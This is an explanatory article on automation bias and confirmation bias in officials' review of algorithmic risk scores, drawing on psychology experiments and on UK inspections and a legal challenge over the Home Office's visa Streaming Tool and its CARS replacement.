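# Automation bias and confirmation bias in human review of algorithmic risk scores, and why assurance checks can miss them

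## Basic concepts of score review, bias and assurance

Public bodies in many countries attach a computed risk score to the cases their staff decide. A statistical model or a fixed set of rules takes recorded facts about a person and produces a number, or a rating such as red, amber or green, to indicate how likely a bad outcome is, for example a false claim, a missed court date or harm to a child. Often an official then sees the score, reads the file and decides the case. Whether the official catches the score's mistakes is a question psychologists have studied in various forms since the 1990s, at first in simulated aircraft cockpits.

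A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support. The screen shows a red rating above the claimant's form, a tenancy agreement, some bank statements and a note of a phone call. The caseworker has perhaps twenty minutes to approve or refuse the claim, and a manager may check the decision some weeks later. The caseworker is the reviewer, the official who sees the score and makes or confirms the decision. If she approves the claim despite the red rating, her decision is an override, meaning that it departs from what the score indicates.

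Suppose the rating is wrong. The claimant moved house twice in a year, which the model weights heavily, but the file contains an ordinary explanation for both moves. The caseworker might refuse the claim because the rating is red, without reading far enough to find the explanation. Psychologists call this automation bias. She might also read the whole file but look for anything that would justify a red rating, which is confirmation bias.

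### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than it deserves. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on wrong advice, such as refusing a sound claim because it was rated red. It also leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as accepting a forged tenancy agreement because the rating was green.

The standard experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on a study with matching design and error rates. In that study, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint.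 Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the screen. One person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

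The aid still improved performance overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without it did better, which was clearly true for the unannounced events, but in the NASA report the aided group gave more correct responses over all 100 events (88.67 against 83.68). A tool can therefore raise average performance while creating new errors in the few cases it gets wrong. The aided participants relied on the tool even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

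Students using a simple simulator are very different from trained officials, but professionals have made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Adding a second person may not help much. When Skitka compared students working alone with two-person crews, the extra crew member made no measurable difference to either type of error.

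People who follow a wrong instruction when better information is in view may have looked at that information and discounted it, or may never have looked. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and telling them how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka interprets this as evidence that commission errors come from a failure to check. Because the scenario pointed out the disagreement to the students, the study cannot rule out that some discounting happens under pressure. But if Skitka is right, the caseworker would probably weigh the explanation for the two house moves sensibly once she read it, and the danger is that a red rating makes further reading feel unnecessary.

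The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools, citing evidence from AI-assisted decisions that include medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. However, the report covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots, and it notes that researchers have little access to data on real use. It is therefore good evidence that automation bias has persisted since the cockpit computers of the 1990s, but weak evidence of how strong the bias is in a benefits office.

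### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is older and more general than automation bias, and it can occur without an automated tool. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, describes it as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". Nickerson stresses that people mostly do this unwittingly. Unlike a defence lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, someone with confirmation bias believes they are evaluating the evidence fairly. It also affects people who have nothing at stake.

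In one experiment he reviews, people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing further triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", they are told that every triplet fits, so they keep their wrong guess.

The underlying mistake has a simple mathematical form. How far an observation $D$ should move someone towards a hypothesis $H$ depends on the likelihood ratio

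$$\frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

and Nickerson reports that people often consider only the top half. Say the bank statements show a large cash deposit. The caseworker thinks, correctly, that 30% of fraudulent claimants have one. If 30% of honest claimants have one too, the ratio is 1 and the deposit is no evidence at all, but to someone who already suspects fraud it looks like support.

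The order of evidence also affects judgement. In another experiment from the review, people watched draws of coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was balanced overall. Participants still leaned towards the urn favoured by the early draws. Nickerson calls this the primacy effect, and it may also apply to a rating at the top of the screen, which reviewers are likely to see first.

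Automation bias affects how much weight a person gives the tool, while confirmation bias affects how they search for and weigh other evidence. One score can trigger both. The caseworker gives the red rating too much credit, treats it as a working hypothesis, and searches the file for support. She finds the deposit, a gap in the tenancy dates and a vague answer in the phone note. Her written refusal lists these and can leave out the rating. A manager who reads it sees a reasoned decision, whereas a refusal based on the rating alone would look poorly supported.

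Two related effects are anchoring and selective adherence. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number seen earlier. For example, a reviewer who sees a score of 80 out of 100 may settle on 65 after reading a file they would have rated 30 without the score. Selective adherence means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes. A caseworker who distrusts foreign-born claimants might accept every red rating given to these claimants but question red ratings given to anyone else. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports something similar in an experiment where teams answered questions with help from two AI systems.

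*AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time when one system agreed with their wrong answer.

### Distrust of a good tool

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject correct advice. In an early paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on it too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Later researchers describe algorithm aversion, where people use human recommendations more than AI ones, and algorithm appreciation, the reverse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that studies have found both, in different contexts.

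Over-reliance is not necessarily the larger problem in a given office, then, since an accurate score does little good if reviewers routinely disregard it. The question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that judges in criminal courts override risk tools at high rates and that the tools have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

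### Three rates and a worked example

Write $F$ for the event that the reviewer follows the score, $W$ for a wrong score and $R$ for a right one. Then:

- the agreement rate is $P(F)$, the share of all decisions that follow the score;
- the over-reliance rate is $P(F \mid W)$, the share of wrong scores that the reviewer followed;
- the under-reliance rate is $P(\text{not } F \mid R)$, the share of right scores that the reviewer overrode.

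They fit together as follows:

$$P(F) = P(R)\,(1 - \text{under-reliance}) + P(W)\,(\text{over-reliance})$$

An office can compute its agreement rate from a database of scores and decisions. Computing the other rates requires someone to establish which scores were wrong.

Two hypothetical offices each decide 1,000 cases with the same tool. In each office, the score is wrong in 60 cases, and reviewers override the score 50 times. Every decision is yes or no, so overriding a wrong score gives the right result.

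| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden (of 60) | 48 | 3 |
| Right scores overridden (of 940) | 2 | 47 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 95% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0.2% | 5% |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 986 | 896 |

South's reviewers follow wrong scores at the same rate as right ones, so they do only as well as they would by reversing the score on 50 files picked at random. They make fewer correct decisions than the 940 the office would get by following every score. North's reviewers have the same agreement rate as South's, but they improve on the tool.

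The agreement rate becomes informative once the tool's error rate is known. If reviewers agree with 95% of 1,000 scores, they override 50 and can correct at most 50 wrong ones. If 250 of the scores were wrong, reviewers would have accepted at least 200 of those, an over-reliance rate of at least 80%.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that how often people follow a tool's recommendations does not determine how accurate their decisions are. If the tool is right two-thirds of the time, people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations may get every decision right or only a third of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found this problem in an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from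 bad.

The over-reliance rate can include errors that the score did not cause. If a caseworker would have refused a claim anyway, her refusal still counts, even though the wrong red rating did not change her decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically decide, see the advice and may then revise. Researchers can then use a narrower measure, such as the one in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which includes only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's and counts over-reliance when the person switches to a wrong prediction. In an office where the score appears as soon as the file opens, there is no initial decision to compare. A high over-reliance rate there shows that reviewers often fail to correct wrong scores, but not that the scores caused the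 errors. Showing that requires a comparison group without the tool, such as the unaided students in the flight experiment.

A score that gives someone a 20% chance of missing a court date is not necessarily wrong if the person misses it. An evaluator has to choose a standard for what counts as wrong, such as the later outcome or the decision that a careful reading of the whole file would support, and the over-reliance rate will depend on that choice.

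### Assurance

The manager who may pull the benefits file is doing first-line assurance, in which managers or peers routinely check decisions made in their own unit. In an inspection, an independent outside authority examines a body's work. British inspectors who looked at a visa rating tool brought the term confirmation bias into this setting, with their own definition. The result of any check depends on which files the checker opens and what the checker can see in them. A manager in the South office who opened only the overrides would miss the 57 cases in which a reviewer followed a wrong score. Other designs include blind review and seeded cases. In blind review, someone who sees neither the score nor the first decision makes a second decision on the same case. A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that the office places among real work to see whether reviewers catch a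 wrong score.

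## The UK visa Streaming Tool and checks limited to decisions that departed from its rating

Inspectors first used the term confirmation bias in this setting when they examined visa offices run by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. In the year to March 2016, the Home Office processed about 2.9 million applications to enter the UK, over three quarters of them for short visits, and it was moving the work into fewer, larger decision centres. In 2015 it began rolling out the Streaming Tool, a program that rated each application green, amber or red before an officer decided it.

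David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, inspected two of these centres between November 2016 and March 2017, one in Croydon, south London, and one in Istanbul. His team read just over 400 case files and observed and interviewed staff. His report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), is the main source on how the tool and the checks around it worked in the early years.

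### How the tool sorted applications

An assistant typed in the applicant's details, and the tool ran them through a decision tree, a fixed series of yes/no questions that ends in a rating. The Home Office supplied the tool with data on known immigration abuse, such as records of people who had broken their visa conditions after arriving. Green meant low risk, usually with some evidence of past compliance. Amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced. Red meant the applicant's circumstances made refusal look more likely. Staff in Istanbul also used a "Super Green" rating for people who had visited the UK before and were applying in similar circumstances, and more junior staff could decide those cases.

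Applications rated amber or red required more "enrichment", the Home Office's word for checks such as verifying a document, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK. Staff in Croydon said that someone had once temporarily deleted a single question from the tool's decision tree. As a result, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber, and officers had to do extra work on them although nothing about the applicants had changed.

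The human reviewer, an entry clearance officer, then granted or refused the visa. Officers worked to daily benchmarks, which managers described as the number of decisions a fully trained person should complete in one shift. For visit visas in Croydon, the benchmark was 75 greens, 35 ambers or 25 reds. Over a working day of about seven hours, that allows under six minutes for a green application, twelve for an amber and seventeen for a red. Istanbul's benchmarks were similar, but in the autumn of 2016 its officers averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each. Senior managers said that borrowed staff and slightly longer days might explain some of the high average.

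Such a tool is meant to reduce the time spent on low-risk cases, and Bolt called the sorting sensible given the volumes. He worried about how a rating could affect the officer who reads it. He defined confirmation bias as an unconscious reluctance to look for, or properly weigh, evidence that contradicts the rating, together with a tendency to rely on evidence that supports it. This definition is broader than the usual one in psychology because it also covers an officer who never opens the bank statements. For green applications, the main danger is closer to automation bias, in the form of an omission error. A tight benchmark makes this error more likely because it leaves the least time for cases where the officer already expects to find nothing.

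### Which decisions a manager had to check

First-line assurance followed a scheme called Review to Risk. Its compulsory "baseline" checks covered decisions that departed from the norm, and a manager had to carry them out before the applicant heard the result. An officer who wanted to grant a red application needed a manager's approval, which could be oral if the manager noted it on the case system. Refusing a green application also triggered a check, as did some facts unrelated to the rating, such as an adverse immigration record or suspected deception. Otherwise, an officer could grant a green application or refuse a red one without anyone else reviewing the decision.

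The scheme also included optional reviews, in which managers took a random "dip sample" of finished cases and checked each one in full. The Home Office set no minimum number, and Croydon's managers told inspectors that they had been unable to do any.

Bolt obtained Croydon's visit visa decisions for January and February 2017. The counts of grants and refusals below follow from his totals and percentages.

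| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Outcome that triggered a manager's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 13,066 (96.36%) | 494 (3.64%) | Refusal |
| Amber | 3,662 | 2,969 (81.08%) | 693 (18.92%) | Neither |
| Red | 6,421 | 3,120 (48.59%) | 3,301 (51.41%) | Grant |

The refused greens and granted reds totalled just over 3,600 decisions, about 15% of all decisions. Croydon had five managers to check them instead of the agreed eight, and two of the five were on temporary promotion. An equal share was 17 or 18 compulsory checks per manager every working day, on top of checks on other types of visa. Bolt thought this workload might explain why managers had neglected other tasks, and he found it hard to see how they could have had the capacity to check any of the 13,000 granted greens as well.

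Where managers did make the compulsory checks, they caught some errors. One Croydon officer had refused a spouse's application partly because nothing showed that the couple had ever met. The manager read the applicant's earlier visa applications, found visits to the partner going back to 2011, and made the officer remove the claim. Bolt concluded that referral to a manager appeared to be an effective safeguard for applications that staff recognised as higher risk. He also found many checks that looked superficial. In eight cases with particularly poor records, the manager had recorded that the notes or the documents kept were satisfactory.

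The rule also changed how much work each decision took. Granting a red application meant finding a manager and justifying the decision, while refusing one meant writing the refusal notice. For green applications, granting was easier. An officer behind on the day's benchmark therefore had a practical reason to agree with the rating, even without any psychological bias. Bolt does not make this point, but it follows from the rule he describes, and this incentive would push decisions in the same direction as the bias that worried him.

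Visitors who were wrongly refused a visa had little chance of getting the decision reviewed themselves. Since April 2015, many people who applied from abroad and were refused have been able to ask for an administrative review, in which an official checks the decision for mistakes. Visitors could not ask for one, according to guidance quoted in Bolt's later report on the same visa operation, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020).

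### What was left on the file

Under Home Office guidance, officers who granted a green-rated application were to keep no copies of the supporting documents and to justify the decision in a written note instead. Anyone who later reviewed the decision would therefore have had little to check. When officers granted an amber or red application, or refused an application, they were supposed to keep the important documents, such as the relevant pages of a bank statement.

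Inspectors read 40 notes on granted visit visas from Croydon and 40 from Istanbul. Twenty-five of the Croydon notes were incomplete or generic, compared with none of those from Istanbul. Thirteen of the Croydon notes used the same template with slight variations and gave no details of the applicant's job, savings or reason for travel. In these notes, officers stated that they had viewed the form and were satisfied with the evidence, and included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low." A manager checking whether the officer had relied on the rating would have found it cited as part of the justification.

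Croydon staff said they were under local instructions to copy and paste the template. The Home Office denied issuing local guidance, although it had earlier told inspectors that officers granting low-risk applications needed only to confirm that they were satisfied with the information. The template was also an unreliable record of the work done. In one amber case, the note stated that the officer had completed "Level 2 Enrichment", but the Home Office later accepted that nobody had carried it out.

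In 81 of the 409 cases in the whole sample, about a fifth, independent inspectors with plenty of time could not confirm from the retained documents that the decision was reasonable. This does not mean the decisions were wrong.

Managers had told the inspectors that the tool was a "work in progress" and that a rating was only an indicator of risk. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating in their defence. In one case, an officer's note wrongly described an applicant's sponsor, a foreign national with limited permission to stay, as a UK citizen. The Home Office replied that the evidence supported the decision, although the written justification was incorrect, and added that the tool had streamed the application as low risk given the applicant's previous travel. The travel history is a fair reason to grant a visa, but the rating adds nothing to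 it, and citing the rating doesn't help settle whether the officer relied on it too much.

### How far the Croydon figures support the worry

As with the two hypothetical offices, the 96% grant rate for greens is not enough to tell whether officers reviewed the files well. If the tool was accurate and 96 of every 100 green applicants qualified, careful officers would grant 96% of them. Officers who never read a green file would grant 100%, so the 494 refusals show that someone was reading at least some of the files, but not whether another 500 applications should also have been refused.

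The red figures are clearer evidence that officers did not simply follow the ratings. Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, even though each grant required a manager's approval. For settlement visas, which allow people to come and live in the UK, they granted 72.22% of reds and only 62.5% of ambers over the same two months. Bolt gives no case numbers for settlement, so the difference may be based on few applications, but officers who followed the colours would not have granted reds more often than ambers.

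Even so, a high grant rate for red-rated applications does not show that the 3,301 refusals were free of bias. An officer can grant a red application when the evidence is overwhelming and still judge a borderline one too harshly because of its rating. It is also debatable whether granting a red application should count as an override. The Home Office said a red rating was a reason for closer scrutiny, so an officer who scrutinised the file and then granted the visa was using the tool as intended.

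The inspectors' file reading is better evidence than the grant rates because they compared decisions with the material the officer had. In the part of the sample balanced between refusals and grants, they disputed 11 of 157 refusals and 3 of 153 grants. They also disputed 16 of a further 99 refusals that they pulled while visiting the two centres. The Home Office later revoked seven of the 27 disputed refusals and agreed to reassess another seven.

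Some of these refusals look like the result of one-sided reading. A delivery driver living in Israel applied to visit the UK for five days with his wife and son. He was one of 700 employees and relatives on a trip paid for by a large soft drinks company. The officer refused him, partly because nothing showed that the company could afford the trip. Home Office staff had already contacted the employer, who had confirmed every detail. The department reversed the refusal after inspectors raised it, but the driver had already missed the trip.

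Bolt does not report how the tool had rated the driver or any of the other disputed applications. Without that information, nobody can tell whether red ratings led to these refusals or the officers were careless. The low number of disputed grants is also hard to interpret. The grants may have been sound, or inspectors may have had less to dispute because officers had kept no documents for applications rated green.

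The inspectors established that the compulsory checks left out green-rated applications that were granted, that Croydon's managers did no random sampling, that the files often lacked the evidence, and that managers relied on the rating when challenged. They only inferred from the design of the system that ratings distorted the officers' judgement. To show it, they would have needed a comparison, such as a second set of officers deciding the same applications without seeing the colour. Bolt was suitably careful, writing of "a risk that the streaming tool becomes a de facto decision-making tool" and of an assurance regime that took no account of confirmation bias. The second claim holds even if the bias was rare, because Croydon had no way of finding out.

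### The Home Office's reply

Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its compulsory checks to address possible confirmation bias in green-rated applications that were granted. The Home Office rejected this, writing that it disagreed with the conclusion that streaming determines how an officer makes a final decision. It said that whatever the rating, the officer had to carry out a range of tasks before deciding, above all to assess whether the application met the Immigration Rules, including the applicant's credibility where relevant.

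The Home Office also denied that its checks had the gap Bolt described. It replied that it had designed Review to Risk to cover all applications, including granted greens. A new version had come into force in every decision centre in April 2017, after the inspection. Its baseline checks included sampling files from all three ratings, plus a daily random check on integrity and quality "which will include Green issued cases". Centres could run further checks on granted greens under a separate heading, "Tactical Operational Reviews". The Home Office accepted a companion recommendation that centres should report every quarter on the optional reviews they had planned and completed.

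The first half of this reply does not address Bolt's claim, which was only that ratings might influence decisions, not that they determine them. A duty to assess every application against the rules does not remove that risk, because the bias would affect the assessment itself. The second half is much stronger. A daily random check that includes green-rated applications that were granted could reveal an officer's mistaken agreement with the rating, provided that the sample is large enough, the manager has time to read the file, and the file contains something to review. The reply gives no sample size. It also leaves in place, at least for now, the practice of keeping no documents for these cases, although the Home Office did promise to review the standard of officers' notes.

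### The 2020 findings on green and red applications

Bolt's second report covered September 2018 to August 2019 and appeared in February 2020. By then the Home Office had standardised the tool. Version 3, in use since early 2018, was a database that gave points for each factor and converted the total into a colour rating. The factors included the applicant's nationality, a year of data on immigration offences by similar groups of people, local risk profiles based on, for example, occupation or sponsor, and details such as age, travel history and reason for travel.

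Inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. In August 2019 Croydon's staff told Bolt that they were granting 55% of red applications from visitors from Africa, and he watched an officer grant two linked red applications once satisfied about the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travelling. Staff put the grant rate for greens at 99.5%. Given that rate, the daily targets and the limited capacity for checking, Bolt wrote that it was "less clear" that officers were assessing every green application on its merits. Croydon's benchmark for greens had by then fallen from 75 a day to 54, but it was still twice the benchmark for ambers.

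A grant rate of 99.5% could have the same innocent explanation as one of 96%. It also cannot be compared directly with the 2017 figure, which covered all visit visas and not just those from Africa. However, the second report adds evidence about the new checking regime that the Home Office had relied on in its reply.

Managers had authorised exemptions from the regime, including "light touch" reviews, because they were short of staff. In September 2018 a senior manager from an overseas centre examined 130 Croydon decisions. According to the resulting report, eight managers had been able to give only light-touch reviews to the work of 45 decision makers over the summer. The report recommended a follow-up in February 2019, but by April inspectors had seen no evidence of one. Some granted green-rated applications did get a second look, because new officers in Croydon started on greens and managers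 checked all their decisions until they judged them competent.

Croydon's managers may not have had the capacity to do all the required reviews. They reviewed 10.3% of all visa decisions in 2017. Refusals of green-rated applications and grants of red-rated ones, all of which required review, alone made up 15% of visit visa decisions in January and February of that year. If those months were typical, managers recorded fewer reviews in total than were compulsory, which would leave none for a daily random sample. The comparison is rough because the annual figure covers every type of visa and may leave out oral approvals. The totals are also not broken down by rating, so they don't show how many grants of green-rated applications managers reviewed.

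Managers in Croydon overturned about 2% of the decisions they reviewed in 2015, 2016 and 2018, but 11% in 2017. The rate also jumped that year in Manila and Warsaw, to 19% and 61%, before falling back. Such sudden changes look more like a change in what staff counted as overturned than a sharp drop in the quality of decisions, but Bolt does not explain them.

He also found two pieces of internal guidance that were hard to reconcile. The Home Office warned in its instructions for running the tool against setting an expected grant rate for each colour, because this "may lead to unconscious bias". But in the table that told managers which cases to check, it wrote that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued" and that refusals should be minimal if staff were refining and using the tool properly. Under this second instruction, an officer who refuses a green case implies that something is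 wrong with the tool.

The Home Office judged the tool partly by how often officers agreed with it. An internal review of Indian applications in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of those rated red and 88% of those rated amber, and concluded that the criteria for streaming "could be tighter". That conclusion is reasonable if officers decide independently of the rating. If the rating influences them, the reasoning is circular, because their agreement partly measures the tool's influence. The tool could then appear to improve just because officers had stopped questioning it.

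Some officers believed that this was happening. Inspectors found concerns about over-reliance on the tool in all four centres they visited, and some decision makers complained that it was "dumbing down" their role. Managers answered that the tool only highlighted known risks and that officers still had to evaluate all the evidence. Staff in all four centres also felt that managers were reluctant to let them delay a decision to make further checks. These are opinions from interviews, though the staff would have had some reason to claim that their own judgement was unaffected.

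Bolt now asked for an explanation of the tool in plain language and for "an auditable review and assurance system that covers all three RAG ratings", meaning red, amber and green. The Home Office (2020) marked this recommendation as accepted, although in 2017 it had replied that such assurance already existed. Its 2020 response describes no assurance system. Instead, the Home Office referred to explanations that a minister had given to Parliament, listed the kinds of data the tool used, and declined to release more, saying that "unscrupulous parties" could use the information to manipulate the system. Bolt accepted that this was a real risk. In a statement published the same day (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, *Inspection report published*, 2020), he asked whether the Home Office had the balance right when the vast majority of applicants only wanted to know how to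 make a successful application.

### The legal challenge and the feedback loop

By this time the Home Office was also facing a legal challenge over the tool. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that works on technology and the law, had launched the challenge in 2019, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*. In June 2020 they applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

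The case centred on nationality. British equality law generally forbids public bodies from treating people worse because of their nationality, but ministers can authorise exceptions in immigration. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that ministers had approved a list of nationalities whose applications could receive a "more rigorous examination". The authorisation covered scrutiny but not the decision itself. The claimants therefore needed to show that a red rating affected the outcome as well as the amount of checking. They argued that it did so through confirmation bias, because an officer who sees a red rating gives more weight to the evidence against the applicant.

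They pointed to the gap in grant rates between green and red applications, and to Bolt's 2017 report, but both are weaker evidence than they look. The blog compares a 99.5% grant rate for greens with 48.59% for reds, but the first figure is what Croydon's staff said about African visitors in 2019 and the second is for all visit visas in early 2017. More importantly, an accurate tool would also produce a large gap. According to the blog, Foxglove cited the 2017 report as stating that the tool had become a de facto decision-making tool, when Bolt had written only that there was a risk of this.

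A nationality could be listed because it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and working illegally. So a listed nationality was more likely to get red ratings, red applications were more likely to be refused, and the refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list. The claimants argued that this feedback loop made the system irrational, since it could class people as high risk merely because it had done so before. Their argument does not depend on what goes on in an officer's mind.

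A small calculation shows what the loop requires. Let $q$ be the share of applicants from a country who do not qualify for a visa, $s$ the chance that an officer spots the problem, and $f$ the chance that an officer wrongly refuses someone who does qualify. The refusal rate is then

$$r = qs + (1-q)f$$

In a hypothetical example, 10% of applicants from each of two countries do not qualify. Officers examine applicants from the first country closely and identify 90% of the unqualified ones. They check applicants from the second country quickly and identify 30%. If they also wrongly refuse 1% of qualified applicants from each country, the refusal rates are 9.9% and 3.9%. The first country then has more than twice as many adverse events per applicant, even though the applicants are equally good. If red ratings also make officers harsher, so that they wrongly refuse 5% of qualified applicants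 from the first country, its refusal rate rises to 13.5%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that unequal scrutiny is enough to start the loop, even when every extra refusal is correct. Confirmation bias makes the loop worse. In addition, only people who get a visa can prove the rating wrong by leaving on time.

It is unknown how strongly the loop operated in practice, because that depends on how much refusals counted towards the list compared with overstaying and other offences, and the Home Office never published the list or the weights. Foxglove claimed in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that people of listed nationalities automatically got a red rating, while the Home Office described the list as one of several criteria that the tool applied together.

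No court ruled on the dispute. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and it suspended the tool from 7 August. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the barristers who acted for JCWI, the redesign would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". In the meantime, officials would not take nationality into account when sorting applications. The lawyers added in their letter, quoted in Hellard's *Home Office to ditch controversial immigration AI tool*, that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary "accepts the allegations in your claim form".

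Foxglove called the outcome the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants got the suspension they had asked for, but the Home Office withdrew the tool before a hearing, so no judge decided whether red ratings had biased officers or what evidence would be needed to prove it. According to EIN, the Home Office replaced the tool later that year with what it called an "interim workflow routing solution".

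## The replacement visa routing system and its 2023 inspection

The interim system that the Home Office introduced in August 2020 sorted applications as "non-complex" or "complex" rather than by colour. An assistant checked each application form against four criteria: the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in the Schengen area or European Economic Area; the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's stated annual income; the applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for two years; and the stay would be shorter than a month. Applications that met at least three criteria were non-complex and went to an Administrative Officer, a junior grade, while the rest went to an Executive Officer, a more senior grade.

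In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. A month later it automated part of the sorting and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). CARS also compared each application with a set of risk profiles, which combined nationality with other details such as an employer or a place of residence.

*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) found 41 profiles that sent applications to the complex stream, covering 21 nationalities. One profile applied to everyone of a particular nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular application centre. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that roughly 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Inspectors expected narrower criteria and struggled to see how the profile would reduce the risk, since it required no specific checks. The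 Home Office replied that sending a case to a senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

The Home Office intended the new labels to separate routing from the decision. A red rating had indicated that refusal was more likely, whereas "complex" was supposed to mean only that the case needed a more experienced officer. But senior officers received only complex cases and cases that junior officers had referred to them, so they knew the label without opening the CARS result. Junior officers could grant a visa or re-route the case as complex, but could not refuse it.

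When inspectors asked how they kept routing and decisions apart, some managers said they wanted caseworkers to see the information behind the routing, because an officer who did not know about a risk might make the wrong decision. This is a reasonable view, but it means the Home Office left the information visible and relied on officers to weigh it properly.

### The 10% rule

Under the new policy, reviewers had to check 10% of non-complex decisions and 10% of complex decisions every day. As written, the policy answered Bolt's 2017 criticism that managers had to check only decisions that departed from the rating. Junior officers could only grant applications or re-route them, so a sample of their final decisions consisted of granted low-risk applications, which the old compulsory checks had left out.

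A junior officer who decided 45 cases a day would have four or five reviewed. If one grant in 100 was wrong, a wrong one would reach a reviewer about once a month. Across a large team, that is enough to reveal a common problem if reviewers recognise the mistakes. The reviewer, who could be a manager or a colleague of the same grade, saw the officer's decision while examining the application.

In practice, the number of reviews depended on who was available. Managers in Croydon and Liverpool, the two centres inspectors visited in January 2023, tried to meet the quota but did fewer reviews when many new staff arrived. Of 100 randomly chosen applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022, a manager or peer had reviewed 16. This does not show that the centres met the 10% rule, because managers also had to approve certain decisions, such as those on children travelling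 alone, and did extra checks on new officers' work.

Inspectors were concerned about the quality of two of the 16 reviews. In one case, an officer had refused someone who wanted to visit a friend for two months, and the manager's full review raised no problems. Inspectors found that the reasons in the refusal notice did not match the immigration rule it cited, and that the manager had wrongly recorded extra checks as complete. The Home Office disputed much of this, saying that the officer had cited other rules too and that the manager had marked the checks as not applicable. But it accepted that the notice contained grammatical errors and should have cited one more rule, so even by the Home Office's account the manager had missed something. Neal could not establish that anyone checked the reviewers' work.

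The old pattern also continued in one local practice. For one nationality, CARS profiles directed staff to make extra checks before a decision. A manager told inspectors that this had created too much work, so officers now decided first and sent a case for the checks only if they wanted to grant the visa. An officer who agreed with the profile's suspicion could therefore refuse the visa at once, without the checks, as with a red-rated refusal under the Streaming Tool.

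### How inspectors looked for confirmation bias

Inspectors interviewed staff, watched them decide cases and read the 100 files. Senior officers in both centres said they judged the evidence in front of them without looking at the CARS result. Inspectors saw nothing to contradict this when they watched officers work. Some officers distrusted the tool, and one said they now had "no faith" in its output because assistants had entered so much information wrongly.

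These accounts are weak evidence that the routing had no influence. As Nickerson stressed in his review, people with confirmation bias mostly do not know they have it, so an affected officer could honestly deny it. Staff had also been trained on the subject, which may have helped them avoid the bias but may also have taught them the expected answer. An observer can see whether an officer opens the CARS result, but not how much less carefully the officer reads a bank statement after learning that a case is non-complex.

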